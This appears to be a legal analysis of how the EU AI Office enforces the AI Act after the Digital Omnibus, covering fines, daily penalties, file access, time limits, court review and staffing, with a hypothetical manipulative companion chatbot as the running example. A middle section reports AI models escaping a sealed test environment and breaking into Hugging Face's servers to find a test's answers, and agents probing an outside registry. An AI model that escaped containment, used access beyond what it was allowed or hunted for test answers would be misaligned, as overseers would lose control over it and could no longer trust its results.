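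The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized company (an SME) as one with fewer than 250 staff and a turnover of at most €50 million. The Omnibus added the category of small mid-caps to the Act. These companies are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of at most €150 million. Under both definitions, a company can meet a balance sheet limit instead of the turnover limit.

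The table assumes that Modelco's corporate group has a worldwide turnover of €36.5 billion.

| Breach | General maximum (the higher figure) | SME with €40 million turnover | Small mid-cap with €100 million turnover | Modelco's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €2.8 million | €35 million | €2.555 billion |
| Most other breaches | €15 million or 3% | €1.2 million | €3 million | €1.095 billion |
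| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €400,000 | €1 million | €365 million |

An SME's fine is capped at the lower of the two figures for every kind of breach (Article 99(6)), but the new Article 99(6a) gives small mid-caps this relief only for the 3% and 1% limits. The higher figure still applies to them for prohibited practices, so the company in the table could be fined more than a third of its yearly turnover. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* omits this exception when it describes the relief for small mid-caps, so a company that relied on it could badly underestimate the fine it faces.

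The exception also means that the maximum fine jumps when a company outgrows SME status. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, but the limit becomes €35 million once it is a small mid-cap. Recital 6 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the new category as a way to smooth that transition. The legislature kept the lower limit for SMEs, but it may have thought manipulation or social scoring too serious to extend that leniency to small mid-caps.

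The percentage applies to the turnover of the "undertaking", which can be much larger than the company that broke the rules. If Hireco, Modelco's sister company, had 30 employees and sold an unlawful product, the AI Office would probably calculate the maximum fine from the turnover of the whole group. The Court of Justice has interpreted "undertaking" this way in the GDPR's rules on fines. Hireco could not claim the SME limits, because the EU definition of an SME counts the staff and turnover of companies under common control.

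### Setting the amount

Article 99 sets maximum fines but no minimum or starting percentage. Instead, Article 99(7) lists circumstances for the authority to consider, including how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, how much they lost and whether other authorities have already fined the company for the same conduct.

Several circumstances would count against Modelco. The chatbot was meant to provide companionship, so its users were likely to be vulnerable, and the company profited directly from the messages. The company's internal messages suggest that it acted deliberately. Modelco could reduce the fine by cooperating, refunding its users and correcting the chatbot before anyone ordered it to. Modelco would have been better off if it had reported the problem itself, since Article 99(7) also covers how the authority learned of the breach.

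The Court of Justice would probably allow the AI Office to fine a company under Article 99 only for an intentional or negligent breach, although Article 99(7) mentions intention and negligence only among the circumstances to consider. The GDPR has a similar list, and in 2023 the court held that authorities could impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. For fines on model providers, Article 101 requires the Commission to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is not a demanding test, however, and a company that released a companion chatbot without testing how it treated distressed users would struggle to show that it had been careful.

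### Breaches that Article 99(4) does not list

Article 99(4) sets the 3% limit for a specific list of duties, including the main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The list leaves out several other duties in the Act, such as supporting AI literacy among staff, monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and reporting serious incidents.

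National law can fill these gaps, because Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties for any breach of the Act. But the AI Office has no national law to rely on, and EU courts require a clear legal basis for any fine. Without a special rule, the Office could have ordered Modelco to report a serious incident but might have been unable to fine the company for hiding one.

Article 75c(4)(a) supplies the missing basis by allowing the AI Office to fine an operator up to the 3% limit for infringing "any applicable provision of this Regulation, including those not listed in Article 99(4)".

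Two companies could therefore face different maximum fines for the same breach. If Modelco conceals a serious incident involving its recruitment assistant after the high-risk rules begin to apply, the AI Office can fine it up to 3% of its turnover. If Toolco, the Irish firm that built a similar tool on Modelco's model, does the same, its maximum fine could be higher or lower, depending on the rules Ireland adopts.

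The clause also has a drafting problem. Read literally, Article 75c(4)(a) puts prohibited practices under the 3% limit, because the ban on manipulation is also an "applicable provision". Modelco might therefore argue for a maximum fine of €1.095 billion instead of €2.555 billion. That argument should fail, because the same paragraph also applies Article 99(3), which sets the 7% limit specifically for prohibited practices, and the words "including those not listed" show that the clause was meant to widen the AI Office's power to fine.

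### Fines for obstruction

The 3% limit also applies if a company disobeys a decision or measure the AI Office has adopted under its investigative or corrective powers. Modelco could be fined up to €1.095 billion for refusing to let inspectors in. Under competition law, the maximum fine for the same refusal is 1% of turnover, although the maximum for breaking the competition rules themselves is 10%.

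A company risks a larger fine for ignoring an information request than for answering it inadequately. If the AI Office orders Modelco by decision to hand over its test results and the company sends nothing, it has disobeyed the decision, so the limit on the fine is 3%. If it sends half of the results, the specific rule on incomplete information applies, with a limit of 1%. That could tempt companies to send something inadequate, but they would still risk daily penalties until they supplied the rest.

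At an inspection, officials must warn the company only about the fines in Article 99(5), which are up to 1% for wrong information. A careful inspector would also mention the 3% limit for refusing entry, since a company told only about the lower limit could complain that the AI Office had misled it.

### Daily penalties

A fine punishes a past breach, whereas a periodic penalty payment puts pressure on a company to obey an order now. Article 75c(5) allows the AI Office to impose one to make an operator:

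- submit to an investigation
- answer an information request made by decision
- submit to an inspection
- give correct and complete answers during an inspection
- carry out corrective measures
- keep binding commitments
- comply with a decision of non-compliance

If the AI Office orders Modelco to remove the manipulative design by 1 June and Modelco does nothing, the AI Office can charge it for each day after that date, up to 5% of average daily turnover. Modelco's group has a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, an average of €100 million a day, so the limit is €5 million a day.

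At that rate, the total would reach the maximum fines in the following times.

| Maximum fine | Amount for Modelco's group | Days of penalties at €5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, wrong information | €365 million | 73 |
| 3%, most other breaches | €1.095 billion | 219 |
| 7%, prohibited practice | €2.555 billion | 511 |

Penalties that continued long enough would exceed the maximum fine, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. Article 75c sets no overall limit on these penalties, and they are added to any fine.

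The number of days is the same for any company whose maximum fine is a percentage of its turnover, because the daily penalty and the maximum fine both rise in proportion to turnover. The 3% and 7% limits exceed the fixed sums once turnover passes €500 million. For smaller companies, daily penalties can take much longer to reach the fixed sums. The small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces at most about €13,700 a day, so its penalties would take seven years to reach the €35 million maximum for a prohibited practice.

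The daily limit is awkwardly worded. The ceiling for each day is "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous year's figures. On a literal reading, "average daily" might apply only to income, which would allow the AI Office to charge 5% of *annual* turnover every day. For Modelco's group, that would be €1.825 billion a day, and the penalties would equal a full year's turnover after 20 days.

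A court is unlikely to accept that reading. Article 75c also requires the penalties to be proportionate, and a penalty that could ruin any company in three weeks would be disproportionate. The phrase comes from the Digital Services Act's rules on the Commission's own penalties. Elsewhere, that act limits national regulators to 5% of "average daily worldwide turnover or income", which is a clearer word order. It would make no sense for the Commission's limit to be 365 times higher.

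The word "income" is also ambiguous. It probably means revenue and covers organisations, such as non-profits, that do not have turnover in the ordinary sense. If it meant profit, a loss-making AI company could argue that its daily limit was zero. The limit applies only "where applicable", and Article 75c does not specify what happens when the limit does not apply.

The maximum is €5 million, but the AI Office could start well below it. A missing document might justify a few thousand euros a day, while a chatbot that was still harming users would justify far more. In competition cases, the Commission can reduce the final amount once the company has complied. Article 75c has no such clause, but the AI Office can still set the daily amount with prompt compliance in mind.

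### The cost of the investigation

In addition to any fine, Modelco may have to reimburse the AI Office for the investigation under Article 75a(1). For example, if the AI Office paid three outside experts to test the chatbot for two months, it could bill Modelco for their work.

For Modelco, such a bill would be trivial compared with a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. It could matter much more to a small software firm whose assistant is built into a very large platform. The SME limits apply only to fines, so the firm could face a maximum fine of €400,000 for giving wrong information and a larger bill for the investigation that exposed it. General principles of EU law would still require the costs to be reasonable.

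If the AI Office closes the case without finding a breach, it should not be able to charge the company anything. It is less clear whether it can charge a company that settles by giving commitments. The company may argue that nobody has established non-compliance, and the AI Office may reply that a compliant company would not have needed to promise changes. The company has the better argument unless the commitments decision finds a breach, though the two sides could agree on costs in the settlement.

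Fines and daily penalties are paid into the EU's general budget, so the AI Office has no direct financial reason to impose larger ones.

### Access to the evidence

Modelco needs to see the evidence behind the preliminary findings to answer them. Article 75d(2) gives it access to the AI Office's file under a "negotiated disclosure", which balances its defence against other people's business secrets. If the two sides cannot agree on terms, the AI Office sets them. The Digital Services Act also uses the term "negotiated disclosure", in an article reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*.

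Modelco has no right to see confidential information, the internal documents of the AI Office and national authorities, or the letters between them. If the Spanish authority's request started the case, Modelco may never learn exactly what that authority alleged. However, the AI Office may disclose and use whatever it needs to prove a breach. EU courts generally disregard evidence on which a company had no chance to comment, so in practice the AI Office will have to choose between keeping a document secret and relying on it against Modelco.

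The Commission proposed more detailed rules on 12 October 2026, in a draft implementing regulation registered as Ares(2026)9589403. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes nine articles on access to the file, the protection of business secrets and time limits. The draft applies to every operator that the AI Office supervises under Article 75(1) and names no company. In March, the Commission had published a similar draft for investigations of AI models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

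Under the October draft, companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. If the AI Office found that Modelco's chatbot made far more payment requests than a rival's, the file would contain the rival's test results and perhaps its design documents. Modelco's outside lawyers could study this material and challenge the comparison, but they could not show it to Modelco's staff.

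This arrangement protects rivals and makes them more willing to cooperate. It could also save time, because the AI Office would have less need to argue over every confidential line before releasing a document. But Modelco's own engineers are probably the people best placed to find a flaw in the comparison. Outside lawyers would need to hire independent specialists, who would know the chatbot less well and might have to ask the engineers questions without revealing why. The cost would be minor for Modelco but serious for a small software firm.

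Article 75d provides for negotiated disclosure to the operator itself, so such a firm might object that the draft leaves little to negotiate. The AI Office could reply that it can already impose terms when negotiations fail. A rule letting selected employees see the less sensitive technical evidence, under a duty of secrecy, would fit the article better than one excluding them entirely.

The draft's rules on business secrets also matter to Modelco because the file may contain its own secrets. These could include its system instructions, its training methods and the results of experiments on its users, all of which would interest competitors. The rules are especially important when the AI Office prepares its decision for publication.

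### Time limits

The AI Office's powers under Article 75c expire five years after the day of a single breach. If the breach continues or recurs, the five years begin only when it ends. Modelco could not escape a fine by keeping the manipulative design in place for six years, because the five-year period would not have started.

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not settle these details, and the time limit for fines came from the member states. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026 that their latest draft would add this limit, along with other curbs on the AI Office's powers (*EU govts closing in on AI law revision*).

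In the final wording, the time limit applies to all "powers conferred on the AI Office by this Article", including the power to decide that a company broke the Act. The AI Office therefore apparently cannot make such a decision once the limit has passed. Under competition law, the time limit applies only to penalties, and the Commission can still make a finding about an old breach if it has a legitimate interest in doing so.

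Rijo reports that under the October draft, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. Competition law has a similar rule, under which a written request for information, an order to inspect, the opening of proceedings and the sending of formal objections each restart the period.

If Modelco removed the manipulative design on 1 March 2027, the AI Office would have until 1 March 2032 to act, unless the five-year period restarted. If the Office took one of the six steps on 1 February 2032, the period would restart and run until 1 February 2037. Another step in 2036 would extend it into 2041, but the ten-year limit would end it on 1 March 2037, assuming the ten years run from the day the breach ended.

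Companies may object that an authority could keep a case open for ten years by sending occasional requests. The ten-year limit partly answers this objection, and if the five-year period could not restart, companies would benefit from delaying an investigation until time ran out. Ten years is still a long time in AI, and by 2037 the employees who designed the chatbot might have left and Modelco might no longer be able to run the 2027 version to test what it did.

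A separate five-year period for collecting the money begins when the decision becomes final, normally after any court case has ended or the deadline for bringing one has passed.

### The state of the October draft

The consultation on the draft ended on 9 November 2026. Ten days later, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response broadly supports the rules on access to the file and on time limits, but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give information to the Commission and equal procedural treatment on time limits.

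The concern about third parties is justified. A former Modelco engineer who gave the AI Office the internal messages would be easy to identify from their content, even if the AI Office removed her name. Restricting the file to outside advisers helps because Modelco would not read it directly, but the advisers might need to discuss the messages with Modelco to challenge them. The AI Office would need to decide case by case how much surrounding detail to withhold.

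The Commission planned to adopt the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026, but there was no public sign that it had done so by early December. The draft carries a notice that it reflects only the "preliminary views of the Commission services", so the final rules could differ.

The gap does not have to stop the AI Office from pursuing a case, because Article 75d already guarantees access to the file and lets the AI Office set the terms when the parties disagree. The rules on restarting the time limit are even less urgent. Even the oldest bans in the Act have applied only since February 2025, so no five-year period can end before February 2030.

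Under the Omnibus, the Commission "may" adopt rules on access to the file, but the implementing act "shall" specify the time limits, including what interrupts them. If the Commission never adopted the rules on time limits, a company could argue that nothing restarts the five years.

### Going to court

Modelco can challenge the AI Office's decision in the EU courts. It would normally start at the General Court, with a deadline of two months and ten days, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

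The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and daily penalties under Article 75c(6), so they can replace the AI Office's figure with their own. If the General Court thought Modelco had deceived fewer people than the AI Office believed, it could cut a fine of €800 million to €500 million without sending the case back. It could also raise the fine. EU courts rarely do that in competition cases, but the possibility gives a company some reason to hesitate before bringing a weak challenge.

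The courts' power is narrower for the rest of the decision. They can annul the finding of manipulation or the order to change the chatbot if the AI Office got the facts or the law wrong, but they cannot replace the order with a different one. For instance, Modelco could not ask the General Court to replace a ban on emotional payment requests with a warning label.

As with a binding information request, Modelco would have to obey the decision in the meantime unless the court suspended it. To obtain a suspension, the company would need to show urgency and a serious legal argument. In competition cases, companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine at once, and the Commission may well accept the same under the AI Act.

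### What becomes public

The AI Office must publish the decisions it adopts under Articles 75b and 75c, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalties. The duty also covers commitments and decisions that close a case without finding a breach. Modelco would be named even if the AI Office cleared it, though it would probably want that result known.

The AI Office has no equivalent duty to publish its decisions under Article 75a, such as the opening of an investigation, a binding request for information or an order to inspect. Users could therefore be unaware of an investigation until it ended. But Article 75a applies a clause of the product law that requires authorities to work transparently and release information they consider relevant to protecting users. If Modelco's chatbot were still causing people to lose their savings, the AI Office could use that clause to warn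 them before it reached a decision.

The published version must respect confidential information. This could lead to disputes, because the details Modelco most wants to hide, such as how it made the chatbot sound hurt, are the ones other companies need to learn where lawful persuasion ends. The AI Office could describe the technique and its effect on users without publishing the instructions that produced it.

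## The Hugging Face intrusion: powers over models and the staff to use them

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, the models were looking for the answers to a security test, and OpenAI had not yet released one of them. Days later, the AI company Anthropic revealed break-ins by its own models.

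Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, 高 reports. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Both accounts could be right if the report arrived after the blog post, or if the AI Office did not tell Parliament about it. The AI Office could not have ordered OpenAI to hand over anything that day, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

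### Two sets of powers

Two sets of powers became usable on 2 August. The powers over general-purpose AI models, in Articles 88 to 94 and 101, have been in the AI Act since 2024. The Omnibus added the powers over AI systems in Articles 75a to 75d.

Articles 75a to 75d apply to companies because of the AI systems they offer, such as chatbots, not the models they make. The articles are often mistakenly described as powers over model providers because the AI Office holds both sets of powers and the best-known model makers also sell chatbots. Modelco comes under these articles only because it sells a recruitment assistant and a companion chatbot. If it sold only access to its model, the AI Office could not use them to search its offices or charge it daily penalties. Zalando comes under them for a shopping assistant on its website, even if it has never trained a general-purpose model.

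Both sets of powers can still be relevant in one case. During an inspection about the companion chatbot, officials might find internal messages about a dangerous flaw in the underlying model. Article 75a(8) lets the AI Office use what it collects for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model. But officials must state the subject and purpose of an inspection, so Modelco could challenge an inspection that was really a search for evidence about its model.

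### What the AI Office can demand from a model maker

If the AI Office suspected that Modelco had not properly tested whether its model can carry out cyberattacks, it would probably begin with a conversation. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred initial tool and expects to continue them alongside its formal powers.

If the answers are unsatisfactory, Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation Modelco must keep under the Act and any other information needed to assess compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the wording. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

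Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Modelco must then give it access, including to source code. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, developers could choose whether to give access. Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions examine Claude Mythos, a model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it received access, "if needed", once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

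Under Article 93, the Commission can ask Modelco to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Modelco can also offer binding commitments, but only on systemic risks, so the article would not cover a promise to publish an overdue summary of training data.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies whether Modelco breaks one of its main duties, gives misleading information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure. For Modelco's group, a misleading answer about the model could therefore cost up to €1.095 billion, compared with €365 million for one about the chatbot. If the AI Office asks about both in one letter, Modelco's lawyers will want to know which article it is relying on for each question.

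Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Access, experts and urgent measures

The Commission set out the procedure for cases involving AI models in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. The regulation was published on 21 July, by coincidence the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect.

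Under the clause on access, the European Commission can demand a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behaviour. It can also demand source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. Its evaluators may receive every level of access that the provider's employees have. A remote connection that returned only finished answers, or that slowed down after a few hundred questions, would not be enough if it materially hindered the evaluation.

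The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. The regulation gives integrity and confidentiality as the reasons. If Modelco could read every test question, it could train the model to pass the test without making the model safer.

The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It normally recruits them through an open call, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Modelco cannot veto an expert, but it may object that one lacks independence, and the Commission may end the appointment if the evidence is unequivocal.

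The regulation's strongest tool is the interim measure, which the Commission can use before it opens proceedings. For example, it can block Modelco from launching a model if early evidence suggests that the model would help criminals attack hospital computers. The Commission must find that Modelco appears to have broken the Act, and it must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

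Modelco would have grounds to contest such an order. Articles 92 and 101, on which the Commission based the regulation, let it adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim measures, and an implementing regulation cannot create a power that the legislature did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency. That is reasonable, but it does not fully explain why a provisional finding should be enough.

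In an ordinary case, the Commission must give Modelco at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, about a week more than the minimum in a case about the chatbot. The answer may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

Modelco receives the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and in exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold documents even from them. An adviser who takes a job with Modelco or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have the documents. The October draft for AI systems also relies on outside advisers, so the Commission seems to want similar rules for both kinds of case.

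The regulation's articles on time limits also mention "periodic penalty payments", but Article 101 of the AI Act and the regulation's recital on penalties provide only for fines. The drafters probably copied the phrase from another law. It does not allow the Commission to impose daily penalties on model providers.

| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under Article 75(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Articles 88 to 94 and 101, in the Act since 2024 | Articles 75 to 75d, as amended or added by the Omnibus |
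| Target | The model's provider | The system's provider, and deployers in the same undertaking |
| Inspections of premises | No express power | Yes |
| Access to the product | Evaluation of the model, including weights and source code | Access to the system and explanations of it; source code less certain |
| Binding commitments | Yes, on systemic risks | Yes, on compliance generally |
| Maximum fine for large companies | 3% of turnover | 7% for prohibited practices, 3% for most other breaches, 1% for bad information |
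| Daily penalties | No | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Interim measures | Yes, in the implementing regulation | No specific clause; urgent use of product-law measures is possible but disputed |
| Minimum time to answer findings | 21 days | Ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| Access to the file | Redacted key documents for the company, the rest for outside advisers | Negotiated disclosure, with detailed rules still in draft |

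The lack of an inspection power is the main weakness of the model rules. If Modelco denied having any internal report on a break-in, the AI Office could demand the report and later fine the company for lying, but it could not send officials to look for it or charge Modelco for each day of delay. In a model case, however, the Office can examine the model in far more depth than the rules on systems clearly allow.

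### Whether the Act covers an incident during internal testing

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The powers over AI systems fit such an incident poorly. A laboratory test is not a product on the EU market, and the Act's duty to report serious incidents involving AI systems covers only high-risk systems. None of the Act's prohibitions is about hacking.

The powers over models fit this case better. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

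Whether the Act applies to a model depends largely on whether the model is already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes pre-release testing more generally. The Commission has a firm basis for its questions because GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was involved in the intrusion. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

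The Commission might respond that Article 55 would make little sense if "development" covered nothing that happens before release. On that view, a company that already has an advanced model on the market must also manage the risks of developing the next one. The Commission could also argue that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, since the intrusion involved Hugging Face's actual servers. This second argument is weak, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its models contained.

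*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The clause on interim measures supports this reading because it mentions preventing a model from reaching the market. But the implementing regulation cannot widen the Act's definition. The Commission has a good case for evaluating a finished model awaiting launch, but a much weaker one for evaluating an experimental model that the company may never sell.

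The definition of a serious incident is also a problem. It refers to the malfunctioning of an AI *system* and lists consequences such as death, serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposed some files and that engineers quickly contained might not qualify. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins at all.

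The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to fine providers only since 2 August 2026. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for a breach that ended in July, because EU law forbids retroactive penalties. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment or an unreported incident.

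### Requests for information from August to December 2026

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

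*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) had reported that the AI Office would probably start with safety and security problems common to all providers, and it did. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, she said, including those that had not published a summary of their training data.

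The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In a case about an AI system, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine. But Article 91, which covers general-purpose AI models, has no separate category for simple requests, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request. Euractiv reports that in practice the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for silence, though answering the first is safer.

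In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. The company had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI interprets the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly. That interpretation may be lawful, because the Act does not clearly say how serious an incident must be, but it leaves the AI Office dependent on outsiders to discover incidents that OpenAI does not consider serious enough to report.

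The next requests were about the break-ins themselves. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews's account.

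By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU matters legally because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level" and Hugging Face is an American company.

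The Commission had not announced formal proceedings or a fine against either company by 6 December, although Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that it was preparing proceedings. The known requests all concern model providers' duties, and there is no publicly known case under Articles 75a to 75d.

The Commission took a similar path with the Digital Services Act, though four months of questions may look slow after an incident of this kind. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recalls that the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months of the rules taking effect in August 2023, and that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic open in December, the AI Office will have moved at about the same speed with fewer people.

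### How many people do the work

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The number most often cited for the office, 36, is the size of its evaluation unit alone, as reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The evaluation unit and the AI safety team are probably the same team, counted at slightly different times.

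Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, and concluded that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This focus is sensible for model safety because a handful of providers create most of the systemic risk, but it would leave little time for the many ordinary chatbots that the Omnibus has put under the AI Office's supervision.

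The Commission had wanted 53 posts for supervising AI systems. Internal transfers account for 15, and the Commission has proposed the other 38 as new posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The new posts therefore appear to be for the tasks the Omnibus added, not for the model work that critics consider understaffed. The 15 transfers could take staff away from that model work.

Recital 29 of the Omnibus, in the EUR-Lex text, calls on the Commission to give the AI Office "adequate human, financial and technical resources", including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Permanent staff are useful because an evaluator on a short contract may leave just after learning how a company's systems work. But the recital is not binding, and it expressly leaves the budget to the usual procedure.

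Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than four times the size of the current AI safety team. Outside experts can fill part of the gap, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Many of the qualified evaluators have probably worked for the companies concerned, which could disqualify them.

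The AI Office needs few staff to send letters to 30 companies but many more to check the replies. If Modelco writes that its model failed every hacking test, the office has to reproduce the tests to know whether that is true, which takes computing power and security specialists. Pour Demain, other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell made this point in November in an open letter that Uuk describes. They argued that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

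The Commission has responded to criticism of its pace mainly by citing work it has already started. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was ready to take all necessary steps. She had used similar words on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could help more than several extra officials, since an engineer at a laboratory may know about a break-in months before outside researchers find it. None of these steps addresses the complaint about verification, and the AI Office has not publicly reported using its power to evaluate a model.

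### Whether an office inside the Commission is independent enough

The Commission both decides whether to fine OpenAI and negotiates with the US government over trade and technology. Soares recounts that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. The Commission has since renewed its efforts to reach a global AI agreement that includes the United States. An official with a strong case against an American laboratory might face pressure to wait until the talks end.

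In its December 2025 presentation to member states, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission argued that the new powers did not require a separate agency because it already enforces competition law, other digital laws and the AI Act's rules on models. The Google fine supports this argument to some extent, since the Commission acted against a large American company at a tense moment.

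The Commission's other argument is that the independence rules do not apply to the AI Office because it is not itself a market surveillance authority. This argument is weaker now than it was in December, because Recital 33 of the final Omnibus gives the Office the same role as such an authority. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, and a company could argue that the AI Office has the same duty. Success would gain the company little, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already obliges the Commission to treat everyone impartially.

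The EU could create a separate agency to supervise AI. Its securities regulator, ESMA, supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them. But a new agency would require legislation and probably several years, during which the few available specialists would be busy moving between institutions, a serious disruption for a team of about 38.

Court review protects companies against politically motivated fines, but it does much less when the Commission avoids a fine for political reasons, because there is no decision to challenge. For AI systems, a national authority that makes a formal request can demand an answer within four months. Under Article 88, national authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, but the article sets no deadline for a reply.

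## The ban on sexual deepfakes and the rules that can be enforced now

The AI Office can use its new powers only to enforce duties that already apply. Since 2 December 2026, these have included bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts the two bans as one prohibited practice, the Act's ninth, while *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts them separately, for a total of ten, because each has its own point in Article 5. Both fall under the 7% limit on fines.

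In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch supported a ban on sexual deepfakes because existing laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly address how platforms spread them. The AI Act now covers the tools that make them.

### What the bans cover

The ban on intimate imagery covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Under recital 12, an image can be realistic even if its setting is absurd, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban. Pictures of partly undressed people that reveal no intimate parts are also excluded.

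That last limit excludes a common kind of abuse. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) mentions AI images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. The ban would probably allow a tool that could make only such images. The researcher Silvia Semenzin gave Soares another example, AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs, which can be a serious violation without being sexually explicit. The narrow definition is easier to apply, and recital 14 relies on it to justify the restriction on freedom of expression.

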